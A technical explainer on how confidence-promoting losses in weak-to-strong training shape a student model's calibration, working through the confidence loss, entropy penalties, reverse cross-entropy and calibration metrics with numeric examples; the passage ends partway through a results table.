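# Calibration and overconfidence in weak-to-strong training with confidence-promoting losses

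## Weak supervision, confident students and what their probabilities should mean

In weak-to-strong training, a capable model (the student) learns a task from the labels of a less capable model (the supervisor), including some that are wrong. The technique began as an experiment about human oversight. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate outputs and then reinforcing the ones the raters prefer. This works as long as raters can tell good outputs from bad ones, which becomes doubtful once a model writes, for example, a million lines of intricate code that no rater can check. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with existing models, using a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the more capable future system.

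### The experiment

Burns and colleagues split a dataset, such as a set of yes/no questions, in half. They fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on the first half with correct labels, continuing its training on this one task. This model, the supervisor, labeled the second half. They then trained a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a separate copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best estimate of what the large model can do on the task when its labels contain no errors. The team ran this procedure on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the human preference data behind ChatGPT.

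The student is trained to match its supervisor, mistakes included, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit it would be a copy, no better than the supervisor. The hope is that a large pretrained model already represents the task well enough for even flawed labels to point it at the right concept. Later theory makes part of this precise. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe the mechanism as filtering, in which the student inherits the components of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may drop the rest. In their two-dimensional example, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another, depending only on whether the large part of the error lies in a direction the student can represent. Their results hold for linear students and squared loss, so they can guide expectations about fine-tuned language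 models but don't prove anything about them.

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and human supervision that could make their results too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they train on human text, whereas today's large models were not trained to predict small ones. Future models may therefore copy their supervisors' errors more easily than the students in the experiments did. The tasks may also have appeared in some form in the pretraining data, which would make the student's ability unusually easy to elicit. In addition, the experimenters can check the student against correct labels for every test question, whereas someone supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer has no such labels, or only a small trusted set.

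### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarise each run in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if all its labels had been correct. In one image-recognition run, the supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, was right on 56.6% of test images. The student reached 64.2%, and its ceiling, the accuracy it reached when trained on correct labels, was 74.9%. It gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of about 41.5%. A smaller student under the same supervisor reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at 57.8%. A higher PGR doesn't mean a more accurate model, because PGR compares each student with its own ceiling.

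PGR doesn't measure the level of the student's probabilities. If it is computed from accuracy, replacing every 0.6 with 0.99 leaves it unchanged, because the chosen answers stay the same. EleutherAI, an open-source research group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, computed PGR from a ranking score instead, which also stays the same as long as the order of the predictions does.

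PGR is still the standard target. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to raise it on a dataset of chat preferences. The best of four earlier methods, tuned by two of the researchers over seven days, reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, though one of their top methods gave no gain beyond noise when the team tried it at production scale. A method that scored 0.93 ends by converting each averaged probability to a yes or a no, with a threshold of one half. Researchers can therefore raise PGR for years without learning much about whether a student is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.9, though this is not a flaw in PGR as a measure of capability.

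### Soft labels, hardened predictions and the confidence loss

On the language tasks, the supervisor's labels are soft labels, which are class probabilities such as 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". Training on this label pulls the student towards 0.7 rather than towards certainty, so soft labels preserve the difference between a clear case and a nearly even one. Hardening a prediction removes that difference by replacing the probability with 1 if it passes a threshold and 0 if it does not. At a threshold of one half, both 0.51 and 0.98 become 1. The chess runs had no soft labels because the supervisor passed on only its single most likely move.

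A naive student, which trains only to match the supervisor's labels, picks up some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured this through agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer, and found that agreement often exceeded the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 80, at most 70 of those agreements can be on correct answers, so the student repeats the supervisor's error on at least 10 questions.

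The proposed remedy, the confidence loss, trains the student partly on the supervisor's labels and partly on the student's own hardened predictions; the next section gives the formula. Suppose the supervisor's label favours "yes" but the student gives "no" a probability of 0.6. Training on the label alone would move the student to "yes". The added term pushes the student further towards "no", so it can overrule the label. The hope is that a strong model is right more often than not when it disagrees with a weak supervisor. But the term strengthens the student's leanings by the same rule whether they are right or wrong.

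In 2023 the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap between supervisor and student. For smaller students it did slightly worse than naive training. EleutherAI, using a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with eight billion, found that it beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets. Their significance tests showed only weak evidence of a typical benefit. The later method with a PGR of 0.93 that Wen and colleagues report rewards confidence in a different way, selecting model updates partly by how far they move predictions away from one half.

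### What a probability should mean

In this literature, confidence is the probability that a model gives to the class it predicts. On a yes/no question it can't fall below one half: a probability of 0.2 for "yes" is a prediction of "no" with confidence 0.8. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration, that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 about 80 should be correct. The exact condition is

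P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when its confidence is lower than its accuracy. A student that assigns 0.95 confidence to each answer in a batch and gets 80% of them right is overconfident by 15 percentage points on that batch. Underconfidence is less well known but also occurs in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, found that one version of a model named Laya was underconfident as delivered.

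Calibration describes groups of cases, so it can't guarantee that any single answer is right. In the same audit, a model called Jev made 6 errors among the 819 Portuguese answers it gave with a confidence of 0.97 or more. These errors don't show overconfidence, since a confidence of 0.97 would allow about 25. Calibration also depends on which cases are grouped together. One multilingual model in the audit had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.045 over all its Portuguese cases, but 0.312 on the cases about dates and times.

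Weak-to-strong training never shows the student how often it is right. The naive student is trained to match the supervisor's probabilities, so its 0.7 is primarily an estimate of what the supervisor would output, while the person using the student wants to know how likely the answer is to be true. These two quantities differ exactly when weak-to-strong training succeeds, because the student is then more accurate than its supervisor. Suppose a calibrated supervisor is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 0.7. If the student keeps that level of confidence but reaches 80% accuracy, it is underconfident by 10 points, and some extra confidence would improve its calibration. But a confidence-promoting loss doesn't use correct labels, so nothing in it stops the student's confidence from rising past 0.8.

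### Accuracy, calibration and ranking quality

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Two students that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly are equally accurate, but if one attaches 0.8 to every answer and the other attaches 0.99, only the first is calibrated. A more accurate model can also be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer image classifier of an older design with a 110-layer one. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. These networks date from 2017, and the comparison shows only that such a gap is possible.

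Ranking quality is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high that confidence is. It is usually measured as the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the audit of decision models, the values were between 0.80 and 0.96. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) shows that ranking and calibration are independent, using an example with one wrong answer and one right one. If both answers have confidence 0.5, the model is perfectly calibrated, since half of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't distinguish between them. If the wrong answer has 0.9 and the right one 0.99, the ranking is perfect but the model is badly overconfident.

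Measurements also show that confidence signals with similar calibration can differ in resolution, which is how much the actual rate of correct answers varies between cases with different confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a verbal, a behavioural and an internal confidence signal. Their average calibration gaps were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 respectively, too close to tell apart statistically, but the behavioural signal had more than twice the resolution of the verbal one. The factor of two is rough because the pooled figures come from different sets of questions for each signal.

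A difference in accuracy alone can also change a calibration score. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) considers two models that differ only in accuracy. Right answers get the same spread of confidence in both models, and so do wrong answers, but the calibration scores still differ. Suppose confidence averages 0.9 on right answers and 0.7 on wrong ones. A model with 90% accuracy then has an average confidence of 0.88 and is underconfident by 2 points, while a model with 60% accuracy has an average confidence of 0.82 and is overconfident by 22 points. This matters for any comparison between a naive student and one trained with a confidence loss, since the loss is meant to change accuracy as well.

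### Which uses need the probability

Anyone who trains such a student or decides whether to rely on it should first ask which of its outputs they will use. If they will use only the chosen answer, a highly accurate student is fine even if its probabilities are absurd. Other uses depend on the student's confidence ranking cases in the right order, or on the probabilities themselves being right.

| Use of the student | What it takes from the student |
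|---|---|
| Answering questions or sorting items, with no review | The chosen answer |
| Reporting PGR computed from accuracy | The chosen answer |
| Sending the 50 least confident of 1,000 cases to a person | The order of the confidences |
| Accepting every answer above a fixed confidence, such as 0.95 | The probability itself |
| Weighing the cost of a wrong "yes" against that of a wrong "no" | The probability itself |
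| Combining the student's output with another source of evidence | The probability itself |
| Producing soft labels for a still larger student | The probability itself |

A team can easily move from one row to another without noticing. It may pick a student for its accuracy, see that it outputs probabilities, and start accepting answers above 0.95 without review. Suppose the student gives 0.98 to its answers in 900 of 1,000 cases. The team would accept about 18 wrong answers if the student is calibrated, but 90 if it is right on only 90% of those cases, and its PGR would not show the problem.

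## How confidence-promoting losses move a student's probabilities

Whether a student's probability of 0.98 can be trusted depends on the target its training loss pulled it towards. With the confidence loss, the target for a single question is simple enough to calculate by hand. It depends on the supervisor's uncertainty and a constant the developer picks, and hardly at all on the student's own uncertainty.

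### The formula and its settings

For a yes/no question x, let f(x) be the student's probability of "yes" and w(x) the supervisor's soft label. Appendix A.4 of the paper by Burns and colleagues defines the confidence loss as

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), h(x)).

Here h(x) is the student's own prediction, hardened at a threshold t. CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. For a prediction p and a target τ it equals −τ log p − (1 − τ) log(1 − p). Because the target enters this expression linearly, the two terms collapse into one:

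L = CE(f(x), (1 − α) · w(x) + α · h(x)).

The student trains with ordinary cross-entropy on an altered label, which is a weighted average of the supervisor's probability and the student's own prediction, set to 0 or 1.

Burns and colleagues set α to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others, raising it linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training. They warn that their released code does not use exactly the same settings as the paper, so anyone who trains with it needs to check its values before applying the arithmetic below.

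The warm-up affects which of the student's answers the loss reinforces. Take a question where the student gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and the supervisor gives it 0.3. At α = 0 the target for "no" is 0.3, and training pulls the student towards "yes". The pull reverses once the target exceeds 0.6, at α = 0.43. In a run that warms up to 0.75, α reaches that value after about 11% of training. Until then the supervisor's labels mostly outweigh the student's own predictions, and the loss later reinforces only the disagreements that remain.

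Burns and colleagues choose the threshold t separately for each batch (the 32 examples that the model processes together) rather than fixing it at 0.5. They set it so that the student's predictions exceed it on exactly half of the batch. They had balanced their datasets so that about half of the right answers were "yes", and the rule builds this knowledge into training. It also keeps the student from satisfying the second term by answering "yes" to everything. The rule had a small or neutral effect in most of their settings and helped significantly in a few. EleutherAI instead set t to the median of the last 32 predictions.

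A random batch rarely contains exactly 16 questions whose answer is "yes", though. If it contains 19 and the student ranks them all on top, the lowest three get a hardened prediction of "no". The damage is far larger on unbalanced data. If only 5% of cases are positive and the developer still hardens half of each batch to "yes", then with α = 0.75, some items that the supervisor gives a probability of 0.02 receive a target of 0.755. Burns and colleagues note that for unbalanced data, the share hardened to "yes" should come from the supervisor's predictions instead.

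### The minimum for a single question

The hardened prediction jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so it acts as a constant in each training step. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the student's probability p is then (p − τ) / (p(1 − p)), where τ is the altered label. This slope is zero only at p = τ, where the loss for one question is smallest.

Let q be the probability that the supervisor gives to the class the student has chosen, and assume that the threshold lies near one half, so that the hardened class is also the predicted one. The student's optimal confidence is

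c = (1 − α) · q + α.

With α = 0.75, the student's optimal confidence in its answer is 0.875 when the supervisor is undecided (q = 0.5) and 0.80 when the supervisor rejects that answer (q = 0.2). Even at q = 0 the optimum is α, so the student's optimal confidence never falls below α.

On a hard task, the floor alone guarantees overconfidence. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained students with the confidence loss on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. The students were right on 66% to 69% of test pairs. If a student with that accuracy reaches the optimum for α = 0.75, it is overconfident by at least about 6 points, whatever labels it trained on.

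At α = 0.5 or more, the optimal probability of the student's current answer never falls below one half, so no label can flip that answer if the threshold stays near one half. When α is below 0.5, a label that disagrees strongly enough can still flip it. At α = 0.25, for instance, the answer flips whenever the supervisor gives it a probability below one third. The loss was designed to let the student keep its answer when the label disagrees, and the lower limit on that answer's optimal probability follows from this design.

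The formula for c contains q and α, but the student's earlier probability affects c only by determining which side of the threshold the question falls on. On each side, the optimum therefore ranks questions by the supervisor's probabilities, regardless of how uncertain the student was. For example, suppose the student starts at 0.55 on one question and 0.97 on another, choosing "yes" both times, and the supervisor gives "yes" 0.7 on the first and 0.4 on the second. With α = 0.75, the targets are 0.925 and 0.85, so the student ends up more confident on the question where it was nearly undecided.

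This could hurt ranking quality as well as calibration. At the optimum, the loss replaces the student's ordering of questions by difficulty with the supervisor's, and the student's is presumably better because the student is supposed to be the more capable model. The supervisor's ordering is still informative if its probabilities are calibrated, and Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated.

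Real networks do not reach this optimum on every question. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned for only two passes through the data on the language tasks and stopped early based on accuracy on held-out weak labels. They also found that larger students agree with the supervisor's errors less than smaller students do, despite having more capacity to fit them. A network that can't tell a group of questions apart does best by giving all of them the average of their targets, so the formula is more reliable for a group's average than for any single question. The student can also keep some uncertainty about a question near the threshold, because the question falls above it in some batches and below it in others. If it falls above in a share s of batches, its average target for "yes" is (1 − α) · w + α · s, and a question with s near one half keeps a moderate probability.

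*Vision Superalignment* (2024), which applies weak-to-strong training to image models, replaces the fixed α with a weight that depends on the student's confidence in each case, so the floor varies from case to case. If the weight rises with confidence, cases on which the student was unsure get a lower floor, which should help the ordering. But the weight is calculated without correct labels, so the answers the student is most confident in get the highest floor even when they are wrong.

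### A worked example

An invented example shows how the floor affects averages. A supervisor is right on 70% of questions and a student on 85%. They agree on 75% of the questions, and the student is right on 86.7% of those. On the other 25%, where they disagree, the student is right 80% of the time. The supervisor's probability for the student's answer, q, averages 0.74 where they agree, 0.42 where they disagree, and 0.66 overall. The supervisor's average confidence in its own answers is 0.70, equal to its accuracy.

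With α = 0.75 the student's average confidence at the optimum is 0.25 · 0.66 + 0.75 = 0.915. Its accuracy is 0.85, so it is overconfident by 6.5 points. With α = 0.5 the average is 0.83, and the student is slightly underconfident. A naive student that had the same accuracy but kept its average confidence near the supervisor's 0.70 would be underconfident by 15 points. Of these three students, the one with the larger α has the more misleading probabilities in the dangerous direction, but the naive student has the largest error overall. (A naive student would often be less accurate than 85%, which would shrink its gap.)

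So a confidence loss can improve calibration on average. The value of α at which average confidence equals accuracy follows from setting (1 − α) · mean q + α equal to the accuracy:

α = (accuracy − mean q) / (1 − mean q).

In the example this is 0.19 / 0.34, or about 0.56. The student's average confidence is then 0.85, as it should be. The match conceals two errors that cancel:

| Questions | Student's accuracy | Mean q | Confidence at α = 0.5 | Confidence at α = 0.56 | Confidence at α = 0.75 |
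|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (75%) | 0.867 | 0.74 | 0.870 | 0.886 | 0.935 |
| Disagreement (25%) | 0.800 | 0.42 | 0.710 | 0.745 | 0.855 |
| All | 0.850 | 0.66 | 0.830 | 0.850 | 0.915 |

At α = 0.56, the student is overconfident by about 2 points where it agrees with the supervisor and underconfident by more than 5 where it disagrees. Calibrating it on the agreements alone would require an α of about 0.49, and on the disagreements alone about 0.66.

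Splitting the questions more finely doesn't solve this. Suppose the supervisor gives probability 0.5 to the student's answer on two kinds of question, and the student is right 96% of the time on one kind and 60% on the other. At α = 0.56, the loss is minimized when the student gives its answer probability 0.78 on both. That equals its average accuracy if the two kinds are equally common, but it is off by 18 points on each. No value of α can give the two kinds different probabilities, because the optimum depends only on α and the supervisor's probability for the student's answer, q.

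The matching value is also hard to use. Its formula contains the student's accuracy, which a developer can estimate only with trusted labels, and changing α may change that accuracy. A developer with trusted labels can instead choose the α that gives the best answers, then rescale the trained student's probabilities, for example by temperature scaling.

### Entropy penalties

An older way to reward confidence is to penalise entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For a yes/no question the entropy is H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is largest at one half and zero at 0 and 1. EleutherAI showed that the confidence loss is closely related to this penalty. If the student's prediction enters the second term of the loss without hardening, the loss becomes (1 − α) · CE + α · H. Dividing by 1 − α gives ordinary cross-entropy plus an entropy penalty of weight α / (1 − α), which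 is 1 when α is 0.5 and 3 when α is 0.75.

With weight λ and soft label w, the minimum satisfies

w = p − λ · p(1 − p) · log(p / (1 − p)).

At weight 1, a soft label of 0.6 from the supervisor leads to a student probability of about 0.82, and a label of 0.9 leads to about 0.98. The distortion is steepest around 0.5, where a near-tie label of 0.51 becomes a clear preference of about 0.65.

With an entropy penalty of weight 1, the loss has a single minimum for each question, which favors the supervisor's answer. If the supervisor gives the student's answer a probability of 0.4, the loss is lowest when the student gives it about 0.18, so the student adopts the supervisor's answer with a confidence of about 0.82. Under the confidence loss with α = 0.5, the student would have kept its own answer with a probability of 0.70. The entropy penalty at this weight therefore makes the student overconfident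 without helping it overrule the supervisor's labels, except where the network fails to fit them. At weight 3 the loss has a second minimum, and a student that initially favors its own answer can keep it, with a probability of about 0.92.

Burns and colleagues tried two penalties of this family, one on entropy and one that rewards squared distance from one half. The squared penalty is gentler. At weight 1, it moves the student's prediction for a label of 0.6 to only about 0.68. Both generally did worse than the confidence loss in fine-tuning. Their appendix prints the entropy term as p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which has the wrong sign for the stated purpose, because minimising it would pull predictions towards one half. Code that implements this penalty needs the opposite sign.

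### Reverse cross-entropy

Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the student's probability and weights it by the label. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the roles. In the definition that Xu and colleagues use, it is

RCE = −p log w − (1 − p) log(1 − w).

This loss is linear in the student's probability p, with slope −log(w / (1 − w)). If the supervisor's label w is above one half, the loss is smallest at p = 1, and if w is below one half, it is smallest at p = 0. Labels of 0.51 and 0.99 therefore have the same optimum. The student rarely reaches the optimum, because the gradient with respect to its logit shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. Where it stops depends on factors such as training length and learning rate, which are unrelated to how often the answer is right.

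Xu and colleagues prove that shrinking every label towards one half leaves the optimum of reverse cross-entropy unchanged in binary classification. If a label of 0.9 becomes 0.54, for instance, the student still learns the same answer from it. They count this insensitivity as an advantage, and it is one for accuracy, which held up in their experiments even when the labels' confidence levels were almost uninformative. It is a disadvantage for calibration, because the student needs to preserve the difference between 0.9 and 0.54.

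One proposed loss uses reverse cross-entropy for the labels with the lowest confidence and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. A label of 0.55 in the low-confidence group pushes the student's probability towards 1, while a label of 0.9 in the other group pulls it towards 0.9. A student that fully minimised this loss would therefore be most confident where its supervisor was least confident. Summing the two losses for every label avoids this inversion. With equal weights, a label of 0.6 gives an optimal student probability of about 0.69.

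The paper also gives a theoretical argument for confident students. It bounds the student's expected error (measured by cross-entropy against the truth) by an expression that includes the entropy of the student's predictions, and Xu and colleagues conclude that lower entropy favours weak-to-strong gains. This argument gives only limited support to overconfidence. Lowering the entropy doesn't necessarily lower the bound, because the other terms also depend on the student's predictions. Overconfidence can also sharply increase the error itself. For answers that are right 80% of the time, the average cross-entropy is 0.50 if the student assigns them a probability of 0.8 and 0.93 if it assigns them 0.99.

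Reverse KL divergence is easy to confuse with reverse cross-entropy, but it equals reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy. Equivalently, reverse cross-entropy is reverse KL plus an entropy penalty with weight 1. Subtracting the entropy cancels the push toward extreme probabilities, so for a single label, reverse KL is lowest when the student's prediction matches the label.

Reverse KL can still produce overconfidence when the student has to give the same probability to several questions it can't tell apart. A lemma that Xu and colleagues take from earlier work shows that ordinary KL is then smallest at the plain average of the labels, while reverse KL is smallest at an average taken on a different scale, which for yes/no questions is the log-odds, log(w / (1 − w)). Extreme labels have much more influence on the log-odds average. With two labels of 0.5 and 0.99, it corresponds to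 a probability of 0.91, while the plain average is 0.745, which would be the right probability if the supervisor's labels were calibrated.

### The product target

Burns and colleagues also tried a target that is the product of the supervisor's and the student's probabilities for each class, rescaled so that the classes sum to 1 (Appendix B). This target needs no batch threshold, and they suggest it might be adapted to tasks where the model generates text. In preliminary tests it beat naive training on two tasks but did poorly compared with the confidence loss.

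On the log-odds scale, the product target equals the student's log-odds plus the supervisor's. The target therefore matches the student's current probability, at a value between 0 and 1, only if the supervisor's log-odds are zero, i.e. if q = 0.5. For any other label, each time the student reaches the target, the target moves further in the same direction. If the supervisor's label is 0.6 and the student also starts at 0.6, the first target is 0.69. Once the student reaches it, the target becomes 0.77, then 0.84, and it continues toward 1.

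Training toward the product target also ends with the student favoring the supervisor's answer. If the student gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 and the supervisor gives that answer 0.4, the first target is 0.86. A student that reaches each target in turn changes its answer at the sixth step. Near q = 0.5, the product target exerts almost the same pull as reverse cross-entropy, which explains why the two share an endpoint.

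Burns and colleagues also tried the geometric mean in place of the product, and it gave no boost. This is unsurprising because the target is then halfway between the two models' predictions on the log-odds scale, and the only stable point is the supervisor's soft label, which also minimizes the naive training loss.

The table below gives the optimum of each loss for an answer that the student currently favours. The last column shows a case of disagreement, where a value below 0.5 means the student gives up its answer.

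| Loss | Supervisor gives the answer 0.6 | Supervisor gives it 0.9 | Supervisor gives it 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (naive student) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.975 | 0.85 |
| Cross-entropy plus entropy penalty, weight 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Cross-entropy plus entropy penalty, weight 3 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
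| Reverse cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Product target | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Proper scoring rules

A loss rewards honest probabilities if it is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (Zhan, Zhou and Shen, 2026) calls cross-entropy the canonical example of a strictly proper rule. For an event that happens 70% of the time, the expected cross-entropy is 0.61 for a forecast of 0.7, compared with 0.69 for an underconfident forecast of 0.5 and 0.76 for an overconfident forecast of 0.9.

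A strictly proper loss is minimized by calibrated probabilities, but this is guaranteed only with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. With limited data, a network trained by cross-entropy on correct labels can still become overconfident, though more data and better fitting lead towards calibration because the loss has the right minimum. If a loss is instead minimized by miscalibrated probabilities, better fitting makes the probabilities worse.

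Expected cross-entropy has zero slope at the true probability, so adding any term with a nonzero slope there moves the minimum. The entropy penalty falls as the forecast moves away from 0.5, so it leaves the minimum in place only when the true probability is exactly 0.5. The second term of the confidence loss always falls as the forecast moves towards the student's chosen class, because it scores the forecast against the student's own choice. The product target has the same defect in a different form, since the target changes with the forecast. Reverse cross-entropy replaces cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, with a loss that is linear in the forecast.

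These distortions would occur even if the soft labels were perfect, so that a label of 0.7 meant a true frequency of 70%. For an example with that label, if the student chose the more likely answer, the confidence loss would drive its probability to 0.85 at α = 0.5 and to 0.925 at α = 0.75. An entropy penalty of weight 1 would drive it to 0.90, and reverse cross-entropy and the product target would drive it to 1. The dependence between examples that the batch threshold introduces isn't the underlying cause, since Zhan and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on the data, that a loss can compare each prediction with the others in its batch and still be strictly proper.

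Removing the added terms doesn't give calibrated probabilities in weak-to-strong training, however, because cross-entropy is strictly proper only with respect to the labels it is given, which here come from the supervisor. In the worked example, the supervisor is calibrated on average, but where the two models disagree, it gives its own answers an average probability of 0.58 and is right only 20% of the time. A student that fitted those labels perfectly would reproduce both the wrong answers and the 0.58 average. A confidence-promoting loss moves the student away from the supervisor's wrong answers, but α or the shape of the penalty then determines how confident the student is in its own.

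## Measuring the calibration of a weak-to-strong student

The optimum of a training loss shows how confident a student would be if training reached it, but real students stop short by amounts that are hard to predict. To find out whether a student is right 90% of the time when it assigns a probability of 0.9, a developer has to compare its probabilities with the correct answers.

### Trusted labels and four models

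The comparison needs trusted labels for a random sample of the cases the student will face in use. None of the models must have been trained on those cases or on near-copies of them. Burns and colleagues kept questions that share a premise in the same half of their data, so their supervisor never labelled questions closely related to the ones it was trained on. A developer needs a second sample of trusted labels to rescale probabilities or choose a checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training), because a student looks better calibrated on labels that were used to adjust it.

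In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this design. They randomly split a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers into three sets of 4,000 pairs. They trained the supervisors and the ceiling models on the first set with correct labels, trained the students on the second with the supervisors' labels, and tested every model on the third.

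For each test case, the developer should save the true label, the supervisor's soft label and the student's raw output, preferably as log-odds. Rounding probabilities to three decimals turns 0.9996 into 1, which erases the order among the most confident answers and makes some scores infinite if one of those answers is wrong.

The raw output must also be recorded before any rescaling, so that it shows what the confidence loss did. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by one fitted number, can undo much of the loss's effect on the probabilities. It doesn't change accuracy, so readers can't tell from an accuracy table whether it was applied. Measuring calibration again after temperature scaling is still useful. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the rescaling removes a confounder that can hide calibration trends between models, and the second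 measurement also shows how much miscalibration a single correction can't repair.

The developer then runs four models on the same test set: the supervisor, the naive student, the student trained with the confidence loss (the confident student), and a student trained on correct labels. The difference in calibration between the confident and naive students isolates the effect of the loss, if both start from the same pretrained model and see the same weak labels. The student trained on correct labels shows how much miscalibration comes from fine-tuning itself. If it is overconfident by 5 points and the confident student by 7, the loss is probably not the main cause of the confident student's overconfidence. The supervisor's results show whether its soft labels were worth imitating.

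The developer should train each model several times with different random seeds, ideally with a new supervisor each time, since a new supervisor makes different mistakes. Every measure should be computed for each run and then averaged. Averaging the probabilities first would measure an ensemble, whose confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members and is usually lower.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

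A reliability diagram sorts the test answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few answers. A histogram under the diagram can show these counts.

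Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With n answers in M bins, of which bin m holds n_m,

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|,

where acc(m) is the bin's accuracy and conf(m) its average confidence. Because of the absolute value, ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy should stand beside it. ECE also ignores ranking quality, so a student that gives every answer the same confidence can still score a perfect zero.

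Guo and colleagues use MCE to mean the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. Yao and colleagues use it for a related measure, the marginal calibration error, which adds up the errors in the probabilities of all classes. On yes/no questions, the marginal calibration error is exactly twice the ECE if the bins are formed from the probability of "yes" instead of the confidence.

Yao and colleagues prove that a student's calibration can't stray arbitrarily far from its supervisor's. If d is the average KL divergence of the student's probabilities from the supervisor's, their theorem gives, for yes/no questions,

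|ECE(student) − ECE(supervisor)| ≤ √(1 − e^(−d)).

The theorem's bound is too loose to replace a measurement. A student that turns every supervisor confidence of 0.7 into 0.925, the optimum of the confidence loss at α = 0.75, has d = 0.22. Under the bound, its ECE could differ from the supervisor's by up to 0.45.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

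Brier = (1/n) Σ (c_i − r_i)²,

where c_i is the confidence of answer i, and r_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It needs no bins. If the answers fall into groups k that each share one confidence c_k, with accuracy a_k in the group and a overall, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = Σ (n_k / n)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first part of the Brier score is the squared calibration error. The second is resolution, which lowers the score when accuracy differs between groups. The third depends only on overall accuracy and is often by far the largest, so two students can have nearly equal Brier scores but quite different calibration. A more accurate student can also get a better Brier score than a better calibrated one. The developer therefore needs to know the individual parts as well as the total.

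Log loss, the cross-entropy against the true labels, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the student gave to the true answer. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the student's confidence approaches 1. It is 1.6 at a confidence of 0.8, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, whereas the Brier penalty can't exceed 1. A few mistakes can therefore dominate the log loss of a confident student. Log loss alone doesn't show whether a bad value comes from those few mistakes, general overconfidence or low accuracy.

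Log loss can also get worse while accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer image classifier during training and found that its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss rose.

### Area under the ROC curve

The ROC curve shows what happens as the developer lowers the confidence required to accept an answer. It plots the share of all right answers accepted against the share of all wrong answers accepted. The area under it equals

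AUC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

for a randomly drawn right answer and a randomly drawn wrong one. This is the ranking quality of the student's confidence. It is a different quantity from the area for telling "yes" questions from "no" questions, which many papers report under the same name and which measures how well the student answers.

The AUC measures only how the confidences are ranked, not whether they are too high or too low. It also doesn't give the error rate among accepted answers, which a risk-coverage curve shows. Comparisons between students need care because different students get different questions wrong. If the confidence loss mainly corrects errors the naive student was already unsure about, the remaining errors are the confident ones, and the AUC can fall even though the student has become more accurate.

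### The running example

In the invented example used to explain the confidence loss, the student agrees with its supervisor on 75% of questions. It is right on 86.7% of those and 80% of the rest. Here the two groups serve as bins, and every answer has its group's average confidence, which follows from α and the supervisor's soft labels.

| Measure | α = 0.5 | α = 0.56 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
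| Confidence minus accuracy, all questions | −0.020 | 0.000 | +0.065 |
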